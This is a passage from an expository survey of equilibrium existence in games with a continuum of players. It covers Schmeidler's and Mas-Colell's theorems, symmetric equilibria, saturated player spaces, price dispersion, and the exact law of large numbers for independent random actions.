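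*Purification, Saturation and the Exact Law of Large Numbers* (Wang and Zhang, 2010) traces how the theorem came from statistics into game theory. Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz applied it to two-player zero-sum games. Radner and Rosenthal (1982) and Milgrom and Weber (1985) pointed out its relevance to games in which finitely many players have private information. In these games, the continuum is the set of signals a player might receive, and a pure strategy assigns one action to each signal. In 2006, Khan, Rath and Sun used a strengthened version of the theorem to treat these cases together with Schmeidler's.

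Balder objected that the strengthened version was already a special case of his own extension of Lyapunov's theorem, with forerunners from 1973 and 1984. The dispute is mostly about priority, but his version shows how general the method is. Payoffs may depend on any finite number of population averages, and the original profile does not have to be an equilibrium. If it isn't, individual players may gain or lose when a pure action replaces their lottery, but the purification can keep the total payoff the same.

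### Proving pure existence directly

The argument so far finds a randomised equilibrium and then removes the randomness. Rath (1992), in *A Direct Proof of the Existence of Pure Strategy Equilibria in Games*, proves existence directly for games in which payoffs depend on the player's own action and the average response of the others. Here we look for a fixed point among action distributions instead of profiles. For each action distribution τ, let D(τ) be the set of action distributions that can arise when almost every player takes some best reply to τ. A pure equilibrium exists exactly when some τ belongs to D(τ).

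The search is now in the simplex, where Kakutani's original theorem applies. The theorem requires D(τ) to be convex, which it is because the player space is atomless. In the road game with identical drivers, let x be the share on A. Then D(x) = {1} if x < 0.6, since everybody wants A, and D(x) = {0} if x > 0.6. At x = 0.6 all drivers are indifferent and any share can result, so D(0.6) is the interval [0, 1] and contains 0.6. Seven drivers who ignored their own effect on traffic could only produce the shares 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on, so D(0.6) would not contain 0.6 and the argument would fail.

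The proof also needs D to have a closed graph. *An Elementary Proof that Integration Preserves Uppersemicontinuity* (Aumann 1976) derives this from Lyapunov's theorem and elementary facts about integrals. If each player's best replies have a closed graph as a function of τ, so do their averages over the population. Milchtaich argues the same way, using a several-variable version of Fatou's lemma (a standard result on limits of integrals), to show that every crowding game on an atomless space has a pure equilibrium.

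Differences between players can make the fixed point easier to see. Suppose that driver i needs 10i extra minutes to reach road B. When a share x of drivers takes road A, driver i needs 10 + 20x minutes by A and 28 − 10x + 10i by B, and so prefers A if i is greater than 3x − 1.8. For x between 0.6 and about 0.93, the share of drivers who prefer A is 2.8 − 3x, which equals x at x = 0.7. In this equilibrium, drivers with i above 0.3 take A and those with i below 0.3 take B. Only the driver at exactly 0.3 is indifferent, so even if drivers can randomise, almost all of them make the same choice in equilibrium as they do here.

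### A game with no pure equilibrium

The extra condition in Theorem 2 is necessary. Schmeidler's counterexample has players in [0,1] and two actions, −1 and 1. Given a pure profile f, let F(i) be the integral of f from 0 to i, which is the number of players below i who choose 1, minus the number who choose −1, both measured by length. Player i's payoff from action a is

u_i(a, f) = |a − F(i)|.

Each player i wants to choose an action as far as possible from F(i), the balance of the players below i. If F(i) is positive, the best reply is −1; if it is negative, the best reply is 1; if it is zero, both actions earn 1.

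Suppose that f is an equilibrium and that F(i) is positive for some player i. F is continuous and starts at zero, so there is a last point s before i at which F(s) = 0. Between s and i, F is positive, so almost all players choose −1. But then F falls from zero and is negative at i, which is a contradiction. The same argument with the signs reversed rules out a negative F(i), so F is zero everywhere. The players who choose 1 must then make up exactly half of every interval, which is impossible for a measurable set.

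Theorem 1 still holds. If every player chooses each action with probability ½, the balance is zero at every point and everyone is indifferent. By the argument above, this is the only randomised equilibrium, up to a set of players of size zero.

Glycopantis (2014), in *Nash Equilibria in Large Games*, studies finite versions of the example in which each player has a small positive weight. With equal weights, the actions 1, −1, 1, −1, … are an equilibrium. The first player is indifferent, the second strictly prefers to offset the first, the third is again indifferent because the first two cancel out, and so on. As the number of players grows, the action changes sign more and more often, and Glycopantis attributes the example's lack of a pure equilibrium to the limiting assignment not being measurable. The alternating profiles do converge weakly, to the profile in which everyone plays each action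 with probability one half.

Glycopantis also notes that payoffs in this game cannot take the form u_i(a, τ). Suppose that half of the players choose 1 and half choose −1. If the lower half choose 1, the player at ½ faces a balance of ½ and earns ½ from action 1. If the lower half choose −1, the balance is −½ and the same action earns 1½, even though the share of players choosing each action is the same in both cases.

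Purification fails here because it can match only finitely many averages, and each player cares about a different one. If player i saw the balance only at the last of the points 0, 0.1, 0.2, … before i, there would be at most ten averages. It would then be a pure equilibrium for the lower half of each tenth to choose 1 and the upper half −1, since the balance at each of these points would be zero and every player would be indifferent. Theorem 2 extends in the same way to payoffs that depend on the average behaviour of any finite number of fixed groups.

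The restriction to finitely many actions also matters. *On the Existence of Pure Strategy Equilibria in Games with a Continuum* (Khan, Rath and Sun, 1994) gives counterexamples when the set of actions is too large.

### Nash's theorem as a special case

Schmeidler presented his result as a generalisation of Nash's existence theorem, and we can recover Nash's theorem for n players from Theorem 2. We replace each player of the finite game with a group of players occupying an interval of length 1/n, so that player 1 becomes [0, 1/n), player 2 becomes the next interval, and so on. We label the actions so that each group has its own, and we set the payoffs from other groups' actions so low that nobody chooses them. The overall action distribution then shows how each group divides among its actions. Each member earns what the original player would earn against independent opponents who mix in those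 proportions.

These payoffs depend continuously on the action distribution, so Theorem 2 gives a pure equilibrium. The shares within each crowd, multiplied by n so that they add up to 1, give each original player a mixed strategy. Every action with a positive share is a best reply to the other crowds' shares, so these strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

In the concert game, the crowd [0, ½) replaces player 1 and the crowd [½, 1] replaces player 2. If two thirds of the first crowd and one third of the second choose B, members of both crowds earn ⅔ whichever concert they choose. Nobody randomises, and the shares equal the probabilities in the mixed equilibrium. The game's pure equilibria, in which both players go to B or both go to S, correspond to everyone in both crowds choosing the same concert. Theorem 2 guarantees that at least one equilibrium exists, but not that it is of a particular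 kind.

This is essentially the mass-action interpretation from Nash's thesis, with one population for each position in the game. It relies on a fixed-point theorem at least as strong as the one Nash used, so it does not give a simpler proof of Nash's theorem.

### Shapley's objection to measurable profiles

Both theorems consider only measurable profiles. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues describe a problem with this that Lloyd Shapley pointed out to Schmeidler in the early 1970s. In a mathematical sense, [0,1] has more non-measurable subsets than measurable ones. If players choose freely, the set of players who take a given action may have no measure, and payoffs are then undefined. The definition of equilibrium avoids this problem because it changes only one player's action at a time, but it leaves open what happens when many players deviate at once.

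Dubey and Shapley raise a related objection to the measurability assumption. By Lusin's theorem, a measurable profile becomes continuous after we remove a set of players of arbitrarily small measure. Players with nearby indices therefore tend to act alike, although nothing in a noncooperative game connects their decisions.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues respond by giving every set of players a size, but these sizes then add up only for finitely many separate sets, not for countably many. For example, if the players are numbered 1, 2, 3, … and the size of a group is its long-run frequency, each player has size zero, but together they have size 1.

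Games with such a population may have no exact equilibrium. Suppose that player n gains 1/n − s from a short cut used by a share s of the population, and gains nothing from the main road. If s is positive, only finitely many players have 1/n greater than s, so almost everybody takes the main road and s must be zero. If s is zero, every player strictly prefers the short cut and s must be 1. The game therefore has no equilibrium, even if players may randomise. The closed-graph step in the proof of Theorem 1 fails here because it assumes that a union of countably many sets of size zero also has size zero. Khan, Qiao, Rath and Sun proved that a player space gives every game of this kind an equilibrium only if size is countably additive. Approximate equilibria exist even without countable additivity. In the short-cut game, if everybody takes the main road, then for any ε > 0 all but finitely many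 players would gain less than ε by switching.

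## Equilibrium as a distribution, and games with infinitely many actions

A profile lists what every player does, and the trouble with measurable sets comes from that list. Often the list isn't needed. A traffic planner, for example, wants to know how many drivers of each kind use each road, not which ones. Mas-Colell (1984), in *On a theorem of Schmeidler*, reformulated the theory without the list, describing both the game and its equilibrium as distributions.

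### A game without named players

In an anonymous game, players differ only in their payoff functions. Mas-Colell therefore describes a game by a distribution μ, which records what share of the population has each payoff function. An equilibrium distribution γ is a joint distribution over pairs (u, a) of a payoff function and an action. It has to meet two conditions:

- the shares of the payoff functions in γ are those in μ;
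- γ gives probability 1 to the pairs (u, a) in which a is a best reply, for a player with payoff function u, to the action distribution τ that γ implies.

The road game with two types of driver is an example of an equilibrium distribution. Half of the drivers face a 3-minute detour on the way to road B, and in equilibrium 60 per cent of all drivers take road A.

| | Road A | Road B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
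| Drivers without a detour | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Drivers with a detour | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| All | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |

The four inner entries are γ. The right-hand column is μ, which is part of the description of the game, and the bottom row is τ. Drivers with a detour strictly prefer A, so their B entry must be zero by the second condition. The others are indifferent and can appear in both columns. Carmona (2005) points out in *On a Theorem by Mas-Colell* that an equilibrium distribution gives the fraction of players with a given payoff function who take a given action, but doesn't specify what any particular player does.

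Mas-Colell's existence theorem covers games with infinitely many actions. If the action set is a compact metric space and payoffs vary continuously with the player's own action and with τ, the game has an equilibrium distribution. In a compact metric space, there is a distance between actions, and every sequence of actions has a subsequence converging to an action in the set. The prices from 0 to 1 form such a set, but the positive numbers do not, and a game in which everybody wants to name the largest positive number has no equilibrium of any kind.

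The proof is another fixed-point argument. For any joint distribution γ with the right shares of payoff functions, let τ be its action distribution. Each γ then has a set of joint distributions that have the same shares of payoff functions and give probability 1 to best replies to τ. This set is nonempty because a continuous function on a compact set has a maximum, and convex because the average of two such distributions is another. An equilibrium distribution is a γ that belongs to its own set, and one exists by the Fan–Glicksberg theorem.

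Convexity needs no special argument in Mas-Colell's approach. Schmeidler's theorem on pure equilibria required an atomless player space and a way of dividing groups of players into parts of the right size, but Mas-Colell's formulation has no players to divide. He regarded the measurability problems of the older approach as insubstantial and called a game with a fixed list of players "a sort of straightjacket", in a passage that Khan, Rath and colleagues quote in *Large Distributional Games with Traits*.

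When all players are identical, μ puts all its weight on one payoff function u. A joint distribution then contains no more information than its action distribution, so an equilibrium distribution amounts to a distribution τ* over actions. With finitely many actions, the second condition is the best-reply condition from the road game. With infinitely many, each single action may have share zero, as each single player does, so the condition is restated to require that the best replies to τ* together have share 1.

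The distribution τ* doesn't determine whether anyone randomises. Mas-Colell's equilibrium is (0.6, 0.4) if 60 per cent of the drivers always take A, and also if all drivers choose A with probability 0.6. He called his result a theorem about pure equilibria, but his definition fits both readings equally well. Sun, Sun and Yu's result on type-symmetric randomised equilibria supports the randomised reading, since every equilibrium distribution corresponds to an equilibrium in which players with the same payoff function use the same lottery. Whether an equilibrium distribution also corresponds to a pure equilibrium depends on the game and the player space.

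### Two meanings of "symmetric"

In a symmetric mixed equilibrium, all players randomise with the same probabilities. In the literature on equilibrium distributions, "symmetric" instead means that players with the same payoff function take the same pure action. Khan and Sun (1987), in *On Symmetric Cournot-Nash Equilibrium Distributions in a Finite-Action, Atomless Game*, call an equilibrium distribution γ symmetric if there is a function h from payoff functions to actions such that γ gives probability 1 to the set of pairs (u, h(u)).

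A game can have a symmetric equilibrium in one sense but not in the other. In the road game with identical drivers, there is a symmetric mixed equilibrium in which everybody takes A with probability 0.6. But h would have to send all drivers down the same road, and then they would all want to switch. Now suppose driver i needs 10i extra minutes to reach road B. Its equilibrium has a simple h that sends drivers to A if their detour is longer than 3 minutes and to B otherwise. This game has no symmetric mixed equilibrium, because no single probability suits both drivers with a long detour and drivers with none.

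Mas-Colell proved that a symmetric equilibrium distribution exists if there are finitely many actions and μ is atomless, meaning that no single payoff function belongs to a positive share of the population. Khan and Sun gave an elementary proof of a stronger result, that under the same conditions any equilibrium distribution γ can be made symmetric without changing its action distribution. Their proof applies the cutting argument from Schmeidler's theorem to payoff functions instead of players. It groups the payoff functions that have the same best replies. Because μ is atomless, each group can be divided among those best replies in the same proportions as in γ.

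Khan, Rath and colleagues remark that, with finitely many actions, Mas-Colell's theorem follows almost trivially from Schmeidler's, since one can treat each payoff function as the name of a player. The function h is then a pure profile.

In *The Nonexistence of Symmetrical Equilibria in Anonymous Games with Compact Action Spaces*, Rath, Sun and Yamashige (1995) tested the conditions with three examples. The first has finitely many actions but a μ with atoms, and it has no symmetric equilibrium distribution. The road game with identical drivers is another such case. In the second, μ is atomless but there are uncountably many actions, and some equilibrium distribution cannot be made symmetric. In the third, the actions are the numbers from −1 to 1, and no symmetric equilibrium distribution exists. They also showed how to construct such a game for every uncountable compact action set.

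### Choosing between t and −t

An example from Keisler and Sun (2009), in *Why Saturated Probability Spaces Are Necessary*, shows how an infinite action set causes trouble. The players are the points t of [0,1], the actions are the numbers from −1 to 1, and the payoff is

u_t(a, τ) = −|t − |a||.

Player t wants an action whose absolute value is t, so the best replies are t and −t whatever the other players do. The game has many pure equilibria, such as the one in which every player t chooses t.

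Now consider the equilibrium distribution in which, for every t, half of the weight is on t and half on −t. Its action distribution is uniform on [−1, 1]. No pure profile on [0,1] produces this equilibrium distribution. If C is the set of players who choose t rather than −t, uniform play requires C to contain exactly half of the players in every interval, like the set of players who choose 1 in Schmeidler's counterexample. No measurable set can do this because, by Lebesgue's density theorem, a measurable set fills nearly all of any sufficiently short interval around almost every point in the set, and nearly none around almost every point outside it.

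In this game the failure is harmless, because it has other equilibria. Khan, Rath and Sun closed off the others in the counterexample they published in 1997, where uniform play is the only possibility. Their construction makes players react to any departure from uniformity, and the following version works in the same way. Let d be the average distance by which actions would have to move to turn τ into the uniform distribution, so that d = 0 only if τ is uniform. The payoff is

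u_t(a, τ) = w(a) − |t − |a||,

where w is a zigzag that depends on d. For positive actions, w is above zero between 0 and d/2, below zero between d/2 and d, above zero again in the next band of width d/2, and so on. It always rises or falls with slope ½. For negative actions, w(−a) = −w(a). As d shrinks, so does the zigzag, and at d = 0 it is zero everywhere. These payoffs are continuous in a and τ, so Mas-Colell's theorem applies.

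Each unit of distance from t or −t lowers the payoff by one unit and raises it by at most half a unit through w. Player t's best reply is therefore t if w(t) is positive, −t if w(t) is negative, and either one if w(t) is zero.

Suppose a pure equilibrium has d > 0. Then the players in the first band of width d/2 choose t, those in the second choose −t, those in the third choose t, and so on. For any point t, compare the players above it who choose a positive action with those who choose a negative one. The bands cancel in pairs, so the two groups differ in size by at most d/2. One can check that the average of this difference over all t equals the average distance of the action distribution from uniform. So that distance is at most d/2. But it is d by definition, which is a contradiction.

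The only remaining possibility is d = 0. Then every player t is indifferent between t and −t, and the players must split so that play is uniform, which is impossible by the density theorem. The game therefore has no pure equilibrium on [0,1], but it does have a randomised one, in which each player t chooses t or −t with probability ½. Keisler and Sun show that the game has only one equilibrium distribution, so it must be the distribution of this randomised equilibrium.

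The example therefore shows that the two readings differ. By Schmeidler's theorem, every randomised equilibrium of an anonymous game with finitely many actions can be replaced by a pure one with the same shares. This is impossible in the example because, although each player uses only two actions, the pairs differ between players and together cover all the numbers from −1 to 1.

The game has no exact pure equilibrium, but it has approximate ones. If the players in alternate bands of width 0.01 choose t and −t, play is within an average distance of 0.01 from uniform and w never exceeds 0.00125, so nobody can gain more than 0.0025 by switching. Narrower bands reduce the possible gain further.

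### The names of the players

The same game has a pure equilibrium if we number the players differently. Player i of [0,1] now gets the payoff function that belonged to player t = 2i if i is below ½, and to player t = 2i − 1 otherwise. The distribution of payoff functions is the same as before, but each function now belongs to two players. The one in the lower half chooses t and the one in the upper half chooses −t. Actions are then uniformly distributed, every player plays a best reply, and the profile is measurable because it is continuous except at ½.

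Both games have the same μ in Mas-Colell's formulation and the same equilibrium distribution, and nothing a player cares about has changed. This is a good argument for his view that the measurability problem is insubstantial and lies in the list of players rather than in the strategic situation. In the first numbering, each player has a different payoff function, so a pure profile amounts to a function h from payoff functions to actions. The counterexample therefore has no symmetric equilibrium distribution either, which is why the same game is used for the non-existence results of both 1995 and 1997.

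We say that a player space realises an equilibrium distribution γ if, however we assign payoff functions to its players in the proportions μ, some pure equilibrium has the joint distribution γ. Khan, Rath and colleagues prove in general that, when μ is atomless, [0,1] realises γ exactly when γ is symmetric. Their paper also covers games in which payoffs depend on players' traits.

Carmona found two cases in which the names make no difference on [0,1]. The first is a game with countably many actions, meaning that the actions can be numbered first, second, third and so on, even if there are infinitely many. To get a pure equilibrium from γ, we need to give each action a a set of players of size τ(a), all of whom have a as a best reply, and these sets must not overlap. For any finite set of actions, the share of players who have at least one of them as a best reply must therefore be at least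 the combined share of those actions. Every equilibrium distribution satisfies this condition, and a version of the marriage lemma by Bollobás and Varopoulos shows that it is sufficient. In the counterexample, every finite set of actions has a combined share of zero, so the condition holds trivially and doesn't help us find a pure equilibrium.

The second case is a game with countably many payoff functions and any compact action set. The players then fall into countably many groups, each with one payoff function, and we can divide each group of positive size among the actions as with finitely many types. For games with continuous payoffs, this gives the following results on [0,1].

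| | Countably many payoff functions | Uncountably many payoff functions |
|---|---|---|
| Countably many actions | Pure equilibrium exists | Pure equilibrium exists |
| Uncountably many actions | Pure equilibrium exists | Pure equilibrium may not exist |

"Countably many" includes finitely many, and the action set is compact in all four cases.

### Saturated player spaces

The game in the counterexample has no pure equilibrium because [0,1] has too few measurable sets. Countably many intervals, those with rational endpoints, generate all of them up to sets of measure zero. If each player has a different payoff function, the payoff functions already generate all of these sets, so none are left for dividing the players who are indifferent between actions.

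One remedy is to make each player a point (t, s) of the unit square, with the size of a group measured by area, and to let payoffs depend only on t. Players with s below ½ choose t and the others choose −t. Exactly half of the players at every t then choose each action, so the distribution of actions is uniform. But this works only if payoffs do not depend on s. If every point of the square has a different payoff function, the difficulty returns, because the square has no more measurable sets, in the relevant sense, than the interval.

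A saturated player space is rich enough for every game. It is an atomless space in which no part of positive size has its measurable sets generated by countably many of them. For example, suppose each player is described by an uncountable family of entries, one for each real number, where each entry is 0 or 1, and the share of players with given values in any k entries is 1/2ᵏ. A measurable assignment of payoff functions can depend on only countably many entries. An infinite sequence of the remaining entries can then serve as the binary digits of a number that is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and independent of the payoff function. The player can use this number to select an action, as with the second coordinate of the square. The player doesn't randomize, because the digits are a fixed part of the player's description.

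Keisler and Sun show that, for any uncountable compact action set, an atomless player space is saturated if and only if every game on it with continuous payoffs has a pure equilibrium. Mas-Colell's theorem is used to prove that saturation is sufficient. A space is saturated exactly when, for any joint distribution of two variables and any assignment of the first variable to players in the right proportions, we can assign the second so that the pairs have that joint distribution. Let the first variable be the payoff function and the second the action. Mas-Colell's theorem provides an equilibrium joint distribution γ, and saturation lets us assign actions to the players so that payoff functions and actions have distribution γ, which gives a pure equilibrium.

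The other direction uses the game with t and −t. If an atomless space has a pure equilibrium for every assignment of that game's payoff functions to its players, then it is saturated. This one game is therefore enough to test for saturation, and both [0,1] and the square fail the test. The result illustrates a theme in their paper, that a space which does better than [0,1] in almost any respect is saturated.

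Saturation also has the advantage that any limit of a game's pure equilibrium distributions comes from a pure equilibrium. This fails on [0,1] in the game with payoff −|t − |a||. In that game, the banded profiles are pure equilibria for every band width, but as the bands narrow they converge to uniform play, which is not a pure equilibrium outcome.

A modeller may prefer to keep an ordinary space such as the square and restrict the payoffs. The 2013 paper *The Necessity of Nowhere Equivalence* formalises this with two collections of sets of players. The smaller collection F contains the sets that payoffs may depend on, and the larger collection T contains those that actions may depend on. T is nowhere equivalent to F if every group of positive size has a subgroup in T that differs by a set of positive size from every subgroup that F can pick out within the group. The square satisfies this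 condition if F contains only the sets described by t. For any uncountable compact action set, every game with payoffs measurable with respect to F has a pure equilibrium measurable with respect to T exactly when T is nowhere equivalent to F.

The condition also helps when payoffs are not anonymous. Schmeidler's game without a pure equilibrium has only two actions, and each player tries to offset the balance of the players below. If we play it on the square, with players reacting to those with a smaller t, the players with s below ½ can choose 1 and the rest −1. Every balance is then zero, so everybody is indifferent and these choices form a pure equilibrium. Otsuka (2025), in *Regularity properties of distributions of correspondences without countable generation*, proves a more general theorem. Payoffs may depend on the joint distribution of actions and traits, where traits are characteristics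 by which players may distinguish one another, such as income or the weight of a vehicle. Under nowhere equivalence, a pure equilibrium exists for any set of possible traits. Earlier theorems restricted that set, for example to compact metric spaces.

### Identical players with a continuum of actions

Games with identical players need none of this. The players all have the same payoff function, so every measurable subset of [0,1] is available for dividing them among the actions. Keisler and Sun list as a well-known fact that on any atomless player space, every probability distribution on the action set is the action distribution of some pure profile. If the actions are numbers, we can give player i the action with a share i of the distribution below it. For the uniform distribution on [−1, 1], player i chooses 2i − 1.

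The mixed reading, the pure reading and the best-reply condition therefore remain equivalent with infinitely many actions, by the same proof as before. Together with Mas-Colell's theorem, this equivalence implies that a game with identical players, continuous payoffs and a compact action set always has a pure equilibrium, even when the set of players is [0,1]. This result is the simplest instance of Carmona's second case.

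An economic example is Burdett and Judd's 1983 model of price dispersion. A continuum of identical shops sells the same good, which costs them nothing to supply. There is one buyer per shop on average, and each buyer wants one unit and will pay at most 1. Half the buyers see one price, from a shop chosen at random. The other half see two prices and buy at the cheaper shop.

Let F(p) be the share of shops that charge at most p, and suppose that no price is shared by a positive share of shops. A shop that charges p sells to ½ a buyer, on average, from the group that sees one price. The buyers who see two prices look at 2 × ½ = 1 price per shop, and each of them buys from this shop if the other price is higher, which has probability 1 − F(p). The shop's profit is therefore

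p × [½ + 1 − F(p)].

A shop that charges 1 sells only to buyers who see no other price, and earns ½. For every other price in use to earn the same, we need p × [3/2 − F(p)] = ½, which gives

F(p) = 1 − (1 − p)/(2p).

This is 0 at p = ⅓ and 1 at p = 1, so prices range from ⅓ to 1.

| Price | Share of shops charging less | Buyers per shop | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⅓ | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
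| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| ⅔ | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A price below ⅓ attracts no more buyers than ⅓ does, so it earns less, and a price above 1 attracts none. Every shop is therefore playing a best reply, so F is an equilibrium. We have to check this directly because profit is not continuous in this game, so Mas-Colell's theorem does not apply. If many shops charge the same price, one of them can charge very slightly less and win all the buyers who are comparing it with another of them.

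For the same reason, the shops cannot all charge one price. If that price were positive, each shop would want to undercut the others. If it were zero, each would do better by charging 1 and selling to the buyers who see no other price. So although the shops are identical, the model has no equilibrium that is symmetric in the sense of Khan and Sun. It does have a symmetric mixed equilibrium, in which every shop draws its price from F.

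In the pure reading, shop i always charges 1/(3 − 2i), so shop 0 charges ⅓, shop ½ charges ½, and shop 1 charges 1. Buyers who see one price pay about 0.55 on average, and those who see two pay about 0.45. In the mixed reading, buyers pay the same averages if the prices that a continuum of shops draw independently have exactly the distribution F.

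## The problem with a continuum of independent coin flips

When players draw independently, the equivalence of shares and probabilities still rests on the exact law of large numbers: if every driver takes road A with probability 0.6, exactly 60 per cent must take it. Economists long took this for granted. In *The Monte Carlo Integral of a Continuum of Independent Random Variables*, Hammond (2023) quotes Robert Lucas's 1980 remark that "with a continuum of agents, there is no aggregative uncertainty" and complains that many later papers assumed the same. Hammond and Sun point out in *Joint Measurability and the One-way Fubini Property* that physicists need a similar assumption when they describe a gas of independently moving molecules by a fixed density.

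The ordinary law of large numbers doesn't show that the share of all drivers on A is 0.6. If we pick an infinite sequence of drivers before they choose, then with probability one the share on A among the first n of them tends to 0.6 as n grows. But a sequence contains only countably many drivers, who together have size zero, so their choices are compatible with any share in the whole population.

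### Kolmogorov's coins

Let each player t in [0,1] flip a fair coin. Let ω be a complete record of the results, and let X(t, ω) be 1 if player t gets heads in that record and −1 if player t gets tails. We want to know whether H(ω), the set of players with heads, has size ½.

Kolmogorov's 1933 construction shows that a continuum of fair and independent coins exists. The sample space is the set of all possible records. The event that k particular players get k particular results has probability 1/2ᵏ, and these probabilities extend uniquely to every event built from such events by taking complements and countable unions.

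The model has too few events. *Individual-Level Randomness in a Nonatomic Population* (Green, 2019) proves that each event depends on the coins of only countably many players. It follows that "H(ω) is measurable" is not an event, where H(ω) is the set of players whose coins land heads. Suppose it were, and let C be the countable set of players whose coins decide it. Then changing the coins outside C could not change whether H(ω) is measurable. But if all the coins outside C land heads, H(ω) contains all but countably many players, so it is measurable. If they instead land so that H(ω) agrees outside C with some non-measurable set, H(ω) is non-measurable, because changing countably many members cannot make a non-measurable set measurable.

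Joseph Doob was the first to tackle this problem (Getoor 2009, *J. L. Doob*). Doob (1937, *Stochastic processes depending on a continuous parameter*) showed that in any model of Kolmogorov's kind with a continuum of variables, every event that contains all the records with non-measurable results has probability one. For coins, the argument with C shows that every event that contains all the records with a measurable H also has probability one. Kolmogorov's model therefore leaves the probability that H is measurable completely open.

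### Adding the missing events

Since the model leaves this probability open, we can try to fill it in. Consider all the records in which H is measurable and has size ½. Every event with positive probability contains some of them, because we can keep the coins that decide the event and set all the others so that the players below ½ have heads and the rest have tails. We can therefore declare that these records together have probability one without contradicting any probability that Kolmogorov's model already assigns. The coins are still fair and independent, and now half of the players get heads with probability one. According to Green, Judd (1985), in *The law of large numbers with a continuum of IID random variables*, gave the full proof that such an extension exists, using techniques that Doob had developed. (IID stands for independent and identically distributed.)

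Unfortunately, the same argument works with numbers other than ½. In the road game, suppose each driver independently takes A with probability 0.6. By the same method we can declare that, with probability one, 30 per cent of the drivers take A, even though each driver still takes A with probability 0.6, independently of the others. Road A then takes 16 minutes every morning and road B takes 25, so every driver would rather use A. Independence therefore does not imply the law of large numbers for a continuum on [0,1], and a modeller who uses Judd's extension has in effect assumed it.

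Green notices the same freedom in a different construction, where the usual technical conditions allow the individual draws to have one distribution and the population another. Green excludes such cases because a continuum stands for the limit of large finite populations, in which the shares approach the probabilities. That is a good reason to choose the extension with the right share, but it comes from outside the model.

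Hammond states the stronger negative result that, on [0,1], the set H is almost surely non-measurable for every sample space. Judd's extension is a counterexample, since H is measurable there with probability one. Khan and colleagues report that Hammond's conclusion does hold if we also require that averages over players and over records can be taken in either order.

### Every group at once

Judd's extension is enough for a road game with identical drivers, who care only about the total share on A. With several types of driver, the law of large numbers has to hold within each type, and the method still works for any finite number of groups. But some models, such as models of insurance, need the law to hold for every group of positive size because, as Green explains, any such group should be able to pool its members' independent risks and leave them almost no uncertainty.

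Feldman and Gilles (1985), in *An expository note on individual risk without aggregate uncertainty*, showed that the law of large numbers cannot hold on every interval [0, θ] for coin flips on [0,1]. Suppose that for each θ between 0 and 1, the set of players in [0, θ] who get heads has size θ/2 with probability one. There are only countably many rational θ, so with probability one this holds for all of them in the same record. In such a record, the set H of players who get heads contains exactly half of every interval with rational endpoints, and therefore half of every interval. No measurable set can do this, so the law must fail for at least one interval [0, θ].

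Schmeidler's counterexample, where each player tries to offset the balance of the players below, has no pure equilibrium because one would require the same impossible set. The game has a randomised equilibrium, in which everybody plays each action with probability ½. But this equilibrium does not describe a population on [0,1] that actually flips coins, because independent draws cannot make all the balances zero.

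Feldman and Gilles observed that the conflict disappears with countably many players, if sizes need to add up only for finitely many groups. Others have redefined the average. Uhlig, in *A law of large numbers for large economies*, uses convergence in mean square, which does not require H to have a size in any single record.

### Independence against joint measurability

The contradiction on [0,1] depends on its measurable sets being generated by countably many intervals, so a richer player space avoids it. A different obstacle remains whatever space we choose, and Khan and colleagues think it may be the most decisive one.

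Calculations with random populations usually average X over players t and records ω, in either order. For example, the average over players of the probability of heads should equal the average over records of the share of heads. Fubini's theorem justifies this when X is jointly measurable. This means that we can build the set of pairs (t, ω) with X = 1, up to a set of size zero, from rectangles by taking complements and countable unions. A rectangle S × E consists of all pairs with t in a measurable group S and ω in an event E.

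Suppose that X is jointly measurable, that all the coins are fair, and that the coins of any two players are independent. The player space can be any atomless space and the sample space can be anything. For a group S, let

Y(ω) = ∫_S X(t, ω) dt,

which is the size of the part of S with heads minus the size of the part with tails. Its square is an integral over pairs of players in S:

Y(ω)² = ∫_S ∫_S X(s, ω) X(t, ω) ds dt.

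Now we take expected values. By Fubini's theorem we can do so inside the integral, which gives

E[Y²] = ∫_S ∫_S E[X(s) X(t)] ds dt.

For two different players s and t, independence gives E[X(s) X(t)] = E[X(s)] E[X(t)] = 0. If s = t, the expected value is 1, but these pairs have measure zero because each s belongs to only one of them. So E[Y²] = 0, and since Y² is never negative, Y = 0 with probability one.

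In a finite population of N players with weight 1/N each, the N pairs with s = t contribute to E[Y²], which equals 1/N for the whole population. With 100 players, Y is typically about 0.1 away from zero, as with 55 heads and 45 tails. In the continuum those pairs contribute nothing, and heads and tails balance exactly in every group S.

The calculation so far gives the law of large numbers for every group S, and this leads to a contradiction. Since Y = 0 with probability one, the integral of Y over any event E is zero, so X integrates to zero over every rectangle S × E. If X integrates to zero over a set, it also does so over the complement, and if it does so over each of countably many disjoint sets, it does so over their union. By a standard argument, X then integrates to zero over every set that we can build from rectangles. One of these is the set of pairs with X = 1. The integral of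 X over that set equals the set's size, so the size is zero. In the same way, the set of pairs with X = −1 has size zero. But together the two sets make up the whole product, which has size 1, so X cannot be jointly measurable.

We can approximate any jointly measurable function as closely as we like by one that is constant on each of finitely many rectangles. In the approximation, the players fall into finitely many groups, and all members of a group share the same coin. Independent coin flips can't be approximated this way, so the function that gives their outcomes is not jointly measurable.

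Proposition 2.1 of Sun (2006), *The exact law of large numbers via Fubini extension*, gives the general result. If a profile of random actions is jointly measurable, and almost every player's action is independent of almost every other player's, then almost every player takes a single action with probability one. The actions may belong to any complete separable metric space, which covers all the action sets considered so far. Doob had already noted the case of independent and identically distributed variables on [0,1].

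Hammond and Sun show that for any jointly measurable function h(t, ω), almost every player's coin X(t) is independent of h(t). If X itself were jointly measurable, we could take h = X, and almost every coin would be independent of itself. Such a coin would land heads with probability ½ × ½ instead of ½, so X cannot be jointly measurable.

The set of pairs with heads is not measurable in the ordinary product space. Every measurable set that contains all the pairs with heads has size 1, and every measurable set that contains only pairs with heads has size 0. We can add the set to the measurable sets and give it any size r between 0 and 1, much as we could choose any share of drivers for road A. Only r = ½ agrees with averaging over the records first and then over the players. To keep the coins independent and get the same average in either order, we have to enlarge the product space more carefully,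 usually to a Fubini extension.

### Equilibria without draws

In a game with finitely many players, it makes no difference whether we give each player a list of probabilities or an independent random action with those probabilities. Khan and colleagues point out that with a continuum of players, it was unclear how to define a profile of independent random actions, and that researchers studying large games stopped using them.

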